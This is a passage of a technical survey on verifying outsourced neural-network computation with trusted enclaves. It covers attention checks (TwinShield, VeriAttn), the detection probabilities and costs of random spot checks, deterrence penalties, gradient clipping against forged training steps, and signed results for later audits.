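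TwinShield also sends the softmax's exponentials to the GPU under masks. The exponentials had taken 92.9% of the softmax's time inside the enclave. The masks can't be uniform over a large range, because e⁸⁹ is already too large for single precision.

To check the exponentials, TwinShield relies on the identity

e^(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) = (e^x₁)^a₁ · (e^x₂)^a₂.

The enclave draws secret coefficients, computes the single exponential on the left, and compares it with the product of the GPU's answers, each raised to the power of its coefficient. If x = (1, 2) and the coefficients are 3 and 2, both sides are e⁷, or about 1,097. If the GPU doubles both answers, the right side becomes 2⁵ = 32 times its correct value. This method is the Freivalds check applied to logarithms, and it fails in the same way if the adversary learns the coefficients.

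Xue and colleagues tested TwinShield on language, vision and multimodal transformers. It ran 4.9 to 7.7 times as fast as earlier systems with masking alone, and 3.9 to 6.1 times as fast with the checks added, so verification seems to reduce its speed by about a fifth.

### Keeping the whole of attention on the GPU

Moving the scores can take longer than computing them. For 6,000 tokens, one attention head produces 36 million scores, or 72 MB at two bytes each. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads per layer, so each layer produces 2.3 GB. At 15 GB per second, transferring the scores for all 32 layers once would take about five seconds. A system that computes the softmax in the enclave has to transfer this much data twice, because the softmax results go back to the GPU to be multiplied by V.

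*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng et al., 2026) presents VeriAttn, a system that avoids the return trip. The GPU does all the heavy steps of attention without waiting for the enclave. It sends back the exponentials and the final products, and the enclave checks one block while the GPU works on the next. The data isn't masked, so the GPU can read all of it. Chen and colleagues leave adding masking to future work, since the enclave would have to undo a mask's effect on several linear and non-linear steps at once.

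To check the product EV, the enclave draws a secret vector g of normally distributed numbers and compares E(Vg) with the GPU's product times g. If the most heavily altered row contains a modification of length ‖δ‖, one check with tolerance τ misses it with probability at most

2Φ(τ/‖δ‖) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Chen and colleagues run ten checks each time. The table applies the formula and ignores rounding.

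| Length of the modification | Missed by one check | Missed by ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| 3 times the tolerance | 26% | about 1 in 680,000 |
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |

V gains one row for each token the model writes. The enclave can't compute the product Vg before the request arrives, but it can store Vg and append one number to it for each new token. With 10,000 earlier tokens and d = 128, each check then takes about 10,000 multiplications per head, compared with 1.28 million for the full calculation.

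The check of the exponentials applies the same identity as TwinShield to logarithms. The enclave draws secret whole numbers aᵢ in advance and uses the same ones for every row. In each row, it raises each claimed exponential to the power of its aᵢ, multiplies the results together, and takes the logarithm of the product. This should equal the sum of the correct scores, each multiplied by its aᵢ. The enclave gets this sum without computing the individual scores by multiplying each key by its aᵢ, adding the results, and multiplying the total by the query. Because the comparison starts from the queries and keys, it also detects errors in QKᵀ. The enclave needs only one logarithm per row instead of up to 6,000 exponentials.

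Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, with 16 virtual processor cores and an NVIDIA H20 GPU. For Qwen3 14B, the table compares the checks with recomputing the same operations in the enclave.

| Operation | Check | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials, 6,000-token prompt | 0.12 s | 2.34 s |
| Product EV, 6,000-token prompt | 0.036 s | 0.41 s |
| Exponentials, one new token after 10,000 | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms |
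| Product EV, one new token after 10,000 | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms |

Each of the four checks detected all 1,000 injected errors and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. The errors were random and changed each affected number by at least 0.01, so the test doesn't measure how much a careful adversary could hide below the tolerance. Even for random errors, 1,000 detections without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.3%.

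The speed tests covered that model and three others: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Phi-4, which has 14 billion.

| Speed-up of VeriAttn | Over the enclave alone | Over the older division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first token, 6,000-token prompt | 3.14–5.19× | 2.60–3.38× |
| Average time per token, 10,000-token answer | 2.21–3.15× | 3.86–5.42× |

In the older division of work, the GPU multiplies matrices and the enclave computes the softmax, as in a direct extension of Tramèr and Boneh's system to transformers. For long answers, this arrangement was slower than using no GPU.

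That result depends on the test's memory limit. Chen and colleagues let the GPU store the keys and values of only 2,000 tokens and kept the rest in the enclave's memory. For Llama 3 8B, the keys and values of 10,000 tokens take up about 1.3 GB, which would easily fit on a 96 GB GPU serving one user. The limit is more realistic for a busy server, where many users share the GPU's memory.

VeriAttn handles the overflow by splitting the attention computation between the GPU and the enclave. The enclave computes its share directly from the keys and values it already holds, then adds its sums to the GPU's before the final division. In a separate test with nothing stored on the GPU beforehand, sending the GPU about half the data usually worked best, and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending everything.

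Chen and colleagues also compared VeriAttn with zkLLM, which verifies the computation with a cryptographic proof instead of an enclave. On Llama 3 8B, zkLLM took roughly a hundred times as long.

### When the enclave can do without repeats

For a fixed weight matrix, the Freivalds check leaves little reason to repeat the multiplication. A masked repeat with a secret coefficient gives similar protection, and the enclave does about as much work for the comparison. But unlike the Freivalds check, each repeat also needs a second run on the accelerator and a fresh mask, which takes another 58.7 million trusted multiplications for the Llama matrix.

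During training, the weights change at every step, so the enclave can't keep reusing t. Tramèr and Boneh suggest checking very large batches together. For the Llama matrix, preparing a new projection and checking every result in a batch of 4,096 tokens would take about 134 million multiplications, compared with 241 billion for the full product.

Non-linear operations are the remaining difficulty. Exponentials have a convenient identity, but normalisation and most activation functions don't, so the enclave must compute those itself. Xue and colleagues found that these took less than 5% of the time when a transformer ran in the enclave. The enclave also needs their inputs. In Llama 3 8B, the outputs of all the weight matrices in the 32 layers come to about 2.8 MB per token, which would take 0.2 ms to send at 15 GB per second. If the data doesn't need masks, the GPU can send it all after finishing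 the token.

This approach fails when a non-linear function is too slow to compute in the enclave and has no mathematical identity that allows a faster check. For such functions, the enclave can recompute a random sample of results or hide fresh test inputs with known answers among the real inputs, but both methods can miss an adversary that rarely alters results.

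## How often to check, and what it costs

Suppose the enclave uses a check that catches every altered call it examines. Recomputation inside the enclave comes close to this, as long as the modification exceeds the tolerance. So do the Freivalds check and the masked repeat with a secret coefficient, because their soundness errors are tiny. The enclave then chooses its checking rate, q. A higher rate detects an adversary sooner but takes more computation.

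### How detection builds up

The enclave misses one altered call with probability 1 − q. If it checks each call independently, it misses m altered calls with probability (1 − q)ᵐ, so

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

On average, the adversary alters 1/q calls up to and including the one that the enclave catches.

| Checking rate, q | Average altered calls up to detection | Altered calls for a 50% chance of detection | Altered calls for a 99% chance |
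|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 21 |

The total number of calls doesn't appear in the formula. At q = 5%, 90 altered calls give a 99% chance of detection, whether the adversary alters them in an hour or over a year.

An adversary who needs only one wrong result is much less likely to be caught. The enclave catches one modification with probability q, so at q = 5% the adversary succeeds 95 times out of 100. To catch a single modification with 99% probability, the enclave would have to check 99% of all calls.

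The formula doesn't apply to unmasked repeats on the accelerator, which never expose copied modifications.

A check can still work even if it catches only a few of the altered calls it examines. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, gives the example of a server that cheats on 10% of requests and a check that catches 1% of the dishonest answers it examines. In that case, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the cheating, even if the service handles billions of requests a day.

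That result assumes that the adversary alters a fixed share of requests. If it alters only ten requests in a billion, even a perfect check would have to cover about 26% of all requests for the same 95% chance of catching at least one. The required checking rate therefore depends on how many requests the adversary needs to alter, which may be a small number even on a very large service.

For the same reason, a clean record doesn't prove that every result was correct. If the enclave checks 1% of a million calls and finds nothing wrong, the adversary could still have altered about 300 of them, since that many alterations would escape detection 5% of the time.

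Checking small pieces of work separately can improve the odds of catching an error without adding work. Suppose the accelerator uses wrong weights for one matrix in each of a model's 32 layers. If the enclave checks 5% of complete passes through the model, it has a 5% chance of catching the error in a given pass. If it instead checks each of the 32 matrix products independently at the same rate, the chance rises to 81%. Against an adversary who alters only one product per pass, both methods have a 5% chance.

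### What the checks add to the work

Let a plain, unchecked call take 1 unit of accelerator time, and let q be the fraction of calls that are checked. Repeating the checked calls on the accelerator adds an average of q units per call. Recomputing them in an enclave that is s times slower adds q·s, so at s = 50, checking 2% of calls doubles the average time per call.

If masking adds a fraction μ to the time of each call, and the enclave masks every original and every repeat, the total time is (1 + q)(1 + μ). The table uses illustrative values of q = 5%, s = 50 and μ = 0.3.

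| Method | Total work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked repeats on the accelerator | 1 + q | 1.05 |
| Recomputation in the enclave | 1 + q·s | 3.5 |
| Masked originals and masked repeats | (1 + q)(1 + μ) | 1.365 |
| Plain originals, masked repeats with secret coefficients | 1 + q(1 + μ) | 1.065 |

Unmasked repeats take the least work but miss copied modifications. When the enclave masks everything, masking the originals accounts for 30 of the 36.5 percentage points of extra work, so lowering the checking rate from 5% to 1% only reduces total work from 1.365 to 1.313 times the baseline.

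Leaving the originals unmasked saves much more, but it lets the adversary choose which ones to alter. It therefore suits a service whose calls are about equally important.

With 10% extra work, the enclave could recompute 0.2% of calls, and an adversary would have to alter 2,301 calls before the chance of detection reached 99%. With the same amount of extra work, the enclave could instead repeat 7.7% of calls with masks and secret coefficients, and the chance of detection would reach 99% after 58 altered calls.

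The real value of μ depends on when the enclave prepares its masks, and it can be far above 0.3 if the enclave prepares fresh masks while the user waits. The model also leaves out data transfer time.

For fixed weight matrices, the Freivalds check makes sampling unnecessary. At s = 50, running the prepared check on every call to the Llama matrix would add roughly 1.6% to the work, while recomputing one call in 20 would add 250%. Sampling remains useful for training and for non-linear functions that have no such shortcut.

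### Throughput and waiting time

The accelerator can continue with later calls while the enclave recomputes an earlier one, so the extra work doesn't always lower throughput. The enclave keeps up as long as q·s is at most 1. Above that, unfinished checks pile up until the accelerator has to wait. In the best case, the running time is the larger of 1 and q·s, compared with 1 + q·s if the two take turns.

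Ge and colleagues measured this in their system for training with differential privacy, using one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an SEV-SNP virtual machine with 64 processor cores. The enclave queues each selected step, and several workers recompute them while training continues. In the table, s compares training entirely inside the enclave with training on the GPU.

| Model and task | s | q | q·s | Measured overhead |
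|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, writing restaurant descriptions (E2E) | 8.4 | 10% | 0.84 | 4.4% |
| | | 15% | 1.26 | 14.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, matching questions (QQP) | 9.0 | 10% | 0.90 | 10.8% |
| | | 15% | 1.35 | 26.2% |
| WideResNet, classifying images (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 2% | 0.40 | 13.0% |
| | | 5% | 1.00 | 30.6% |

For RoBERTa-large at a 10% checking rate, alternating between training and checking would have added about 90% to the running time, but the queue kept the increase to 10.8%. At 15%, the enclave could no longer keep up, and a full queue blocked training for 345 seconds, up from 62.

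Some overhead remains even when the enclave has spare capacity, because the GPU has to wait for the enclave's response at every step. On the same task with the smaller RoBERTa-base, this waiting made up 47 of the 84 seconds the system added at a 10% rate.

These timings cover one pass through the data with a fixed number of checks. If independent coin flips decided when to check, the number of checks and the running time would vary. The results also depend on the GPU's speed relative to the enclave's. If eight such GPUs shared one enclave, s would rise to about 72 for RoBERTa-large, and the enclave could keep up only at checking rates below 1.4%.

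**Checking before use.** A user who waits for an answer cares more about latency than throughput. Suppose a call takes two seconds and the enclave recomputes each selected answer before releasing it. At s = 50, a checked answer takes 102 seconds. At q = 5%, the average wait is 7 seconds, but 95% of users wait two seconds and the rest wait 102. If the check repeated the call on the accelerator instead, a checked answer would take about four seconds in total, plus the random delay.

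Holding back the selected answers doesn't protect users whose answers the enclave never selects. At q = 5%, an adversary who alters every call gets an average of 19 wrong answers accepted before the enclave catches one.

**Checking afterwards.** The enclave can release every answer immediately and finish the checks later. Users don't wait for the checks, but more wrong answers get through. On a service that handles 100 calls per second, an adversary who alters every answer will alter one selected for checking after about 0.2 seconds at q = 5%. If that check finishes ten minutes later, the service will have released another 60,000 wrong answers. Shortening the delay would help far more than raising the checking rate.

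Late checks therefore suit training better than live services. But a service could release ordinary answers immediately and hold back only results that trigger something irreversible, such as a payment, until the enclave has checked them.

### When the risk of detection deters cheating

The enclave doesn't need to catch every modification if the risk makes cheating unprofitable. Let G be the adversary's gain if a modification goes undetected and L its loss if the enclave catches it. The expected profit from altering one call is

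(1 − q)G − qL.

This is negative when

q > G / (G + L).

If the loss is 19 times the gain, the enclave has to check more than 5% of calls. At a 1% checking rate, the loss has to exceed 99 times the gain.

Checks that are unlikely to catch cheating require large penalties. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) calculates these penalties for a system in which a worker proves randomly selected parts of a language model's computation. If one part of a 70-billion-parameter model's computation is invalid, an audit finds it with probability 3/161, or about 1.9%. The penalty must exceed 53.7 times the worker's gain if the client audits every task, and 537 times if it audits one in ten. These figures assume that the worker keeps the gain even when caught, which makes the condition slightly stricter than the one above.

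*Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) applies similar reasoning to a database owner who pays a server to answer queries. A server that fails an audit pays a penalty and the cost of the audit. If the penalty is very high, the owner can audit rarely, but the server starts to cheat if the audit rate falls below a certain level.

The threat of checking also has to be credible, since an owner might announce a checking rate and then skip the checks to save money. An enclave can avoid this problem because attestation shows the accelerator's owner which code is running, including the code that determines when to check.

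The condition changes if the adversary needs to alter k calls before it gains anything. It escapes every check with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so cheating is unprofitable when

q > 1 − (L / (G + L))^(1/k).

If the adversary's gain from cheating equals its loss from being caught, the enclave must check more than 50% of calls when one altered call is enough, but only 1.4% when the adversary must alter 50. Limiting the effect of each call can therefore deter cheating without more checks.

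The enclave can also check calls that are valuable to the adversary more often. Suppose 10% of calls need a checking rate of 20% and the rest need only 1%. With separate rates, the enclave checks 2.9% of calls on average, instead of the 20% that a single rate would require. This works only if the enclave can tell which calls are valuable.

There are several situations in which the deterrence condition doesn't apply:

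- **The adversary doesn't bear the loss.** An intruder in a cloud company's system may not care if the company loses its customers.
- **The gain is unknown or very large.** One altered medical or financial decision could be worth more than any penalty the owner can pay.
- **The client can't enforce the penalty.** A mismatch may come from a faulty chip, and a court may not accept the client's own record of it.
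- **The adversary can copy its modifications.** Unmasked repeats then pose no risk to it.

A deposit can make the penalty easier to collect. The contracts in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* require a deposit larger than the benefit of cheating, including any benefit from outside the contract. They also require a deterministic task with a result that is hard to guess. Smart contracts can respond slowly, so the method doesn't suit urgent work such as running most chatbots.

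### Limiting what an unchecked step can do

In training, a single altered step can replace the whole model. Each step produces a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how to change the weights. If the enclave accepted gradients of any size, the adversary could wait until the last step and submit one that turns the honest model into its own. At q = 10%, this would succeed 90% of the time.

*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022), the later form of the GOAT system, combines random checks with gradient clipping, which forces every gradient into a narrow range. The enclave chooses the training examples and supplies the random seeds. The GPU computes the gradient, and the enclave clips it and updates the weights. The enclave selects some steps at random and later recomputes their gradients from saved copies of the model. Because it clips the gradient at every step, an unchecked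 step can change the weights only a little.

Tests of the method used backdoor attacks, which train a model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The adversary added the pattern to half the images in each altered batch and changed their labels. The table shows results for the image model ResNet34 on ImageNet, with the last five layers retrained. The final column gives the checking rate needed to keep the adversary's chance of escaping detection below 0.1%.

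| Classes attacked | Clipping limit | Accuracy on normal images | Success of the backdoor | Altered steps | Checking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 or 5 | 71% | 100% | 280 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 57% | 99% | 2,540 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 2 or 5 | 71% | 93% | 181 | 3.8% |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 57% | 92% | 1,380 | 0.5% |

The clipping limits of 2 and 5 gave identical results, which suggests that neither restricted this attack much. The limit of 0.0005 forced the adversary to alter about eight or nine times as many steps, but even without an attack, the model reached only about 61% accuracy with this limit, compared with 72% under a looser one. Training without clipping was unstable and reached only 1%, so the experiment doesn't show how few steps an unrestricted attack would have needed.

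Tight clipping did less harm on CIFAR-10, where a limit of 0.0005 barely affected accuracy as long as the learning rate was suitable.

The experiment probably overestimates how many steps a determined adversary needs. The attack used gradients computed from altered images, but an adversary who controls the GPU can submit any numbers. They could calculate the gradient that moves the weights most directly toward a model with a backdoor, which would take fewer steps and be more likely to escape the checks.

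The published guarantees depend on the number of altered steps, not just their share. The 2020 preprint by Asvadishirehjini and colleagues says that checking 10% of steps would detect five altered steps in 100,000 with more than 99.9% probability, but the correct figure is 41%. The claim holds if the adversary continues at the same rate for about 1.4 million steps, altering roughly 70. The 2022 version corrects the example to 70 altered steps in a million.

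On ResNet34, the GPU processed about 60 images per second and the enclave about 1.5, so s, the ratio of their speeds, was about 40. An enclave can keep up with that GPU at checking rates up to 2.5%. At 3.8%, training would take about one and a half times as long as on the GPU alone, but would be about 26 times as fast as in the enclave alone. The Freivalds check on matrix products made the enclave's recomputation about 2.2 times as fast for VGG models, but 1.2 times as fast for ResNets.

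Ge and colleagues tested an adversary who calculates its gradients directly. The adversary is a company that promises to train with differential privacy, which adds noise and makes the model less accurate. The company secretly trains a second model without the noise and submits forged gradients that pull the certified model toward the second one. The enclave rejects any gradient above the normal size limit, even on steps it doesn't check.

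With 50 forged steps, the best of three attacks improved the results by less than one percentage point on most tasks. The largest gain was about 2.3 points, on a dataset of shopping records. Two standard tests showed no measurable increase in what the model revealed about its training data. At a 10% checking rate, the enclave has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of the 50 forged steps, so a company would take a large risk for little benefit.

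The case is weaker for image models, where checks take longer and the group used rates of 2% and 5%. At these rates, the enclave has a 64% and 92% chance, respectively, of detecting an attack that forges 50 steps. The group argues that an attacker must forge more steps to get a useful gain on image models. On CIFAR-10, 120 forged steps made little difference under strong privacy settings, but raised accuracy from 72% to 85% under the weakest setting. At a 2% checking rate, an attack of that length would escape detection about 9% of the time.

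These experiments assume that the company wants a more accurate model. An adversary might instead forge steps to expose one person's data. Ge and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a small number of such steps could increase the privacy loss by a factor of hundreds. They argue that a company would have little reason to do this, but that argument doesn't apply to an intruder.

### Signing results for a later audit

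A penalty is easier to enforce if the client can prove who returned the wrong result. *MazeNet* (Shanker, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) requires the cloud company to sign the inputs and outputs of every part of the model that runs outside an enclave. The enclave verifies each signature before it uses the data. An auditor can later recompute some of the signed results in an enclave, on the client's own machines or at another cloud company that doesn't collude with the first.

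A valid signature prevents the company from later denying that it returned the result, but it doesn't show that the result is correct. The method is therefore useful for deterrence, but it doesn't stop the client from using a wrong result before anyone finds the error.

MazeNet mainly aims to hide the model's weights. It splits the model into several parts, keeps some in enclaves, and adds fake neurons and layers to the rest. The untrusted machine computes all of the remaining parts, including their non-linear layers, and the enclave discards the fake outputs. This avoids a round trip after every linear layer, but the fake neurons and layers greatly increase computation. The gains in the table are relative to running the original model in one enclave.

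| Model | Computation compared with the original | Improvement in throughput | Improvement in latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5× | up to 30× | 5× (from 3 to 0.6 seconds) |
| ResNet50 | 8× | between 2× and 30× | none |
| DenseNet201 | 6× | 2× | none |

The audits run when the system is idle, so they don't slow down the service. Signatures do slow it down, because the company must create them and the enclave must verify them before the next part can start. For ResNet50 and DenseNet201, signatures and data transfers together took more time than the neural-network operations that a faster machine could speed up.

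The comparison also favours MazeNet because it used more hardware. The original model ran on one desktop computer with 128 MB of protected memory, while MazeNet ran on three such computers and a 36-core server. None of these tests used a GPU.

Shanker and colleagues don't specify an audit rate or a probability of detection. The formulas above would apply if the auditor chose calls at random and the company couldn't predict which ones. The auditor needs the original data. VGG16 transfers about 10 MB per image, so at eight images per second, storing all of it would take 6.9 TB a day. Selecting 5% of the calls as soon as the signed results arrive would reduce this to about 350 GB a day.

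*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for fine-tuning and running models that reduces the client's storage further. The provider divides the model into blocks of layers, records the data that passes between them, and sends the client only hashes of these records, optionally signed. During an audit, the enclave compares the stored records with the hashes, then recomputes a few selected blocks. The main computation needs no enclave, and the audit needs only enough protected memory for one block at a time.

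An auditor with complete records can also choose which parts of training to check. Ge and colleagues suggest checking more often in the phases where forged gradients have the most effect and less often elsewhere, keeping the average rate the same. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how sealed rankings of training intervals, by loss and by weight-update size, affect how much training an auditor has to replay. The auditor must keep its choice secret until the trainer has committed to the records, as with the enclave's coin flips.
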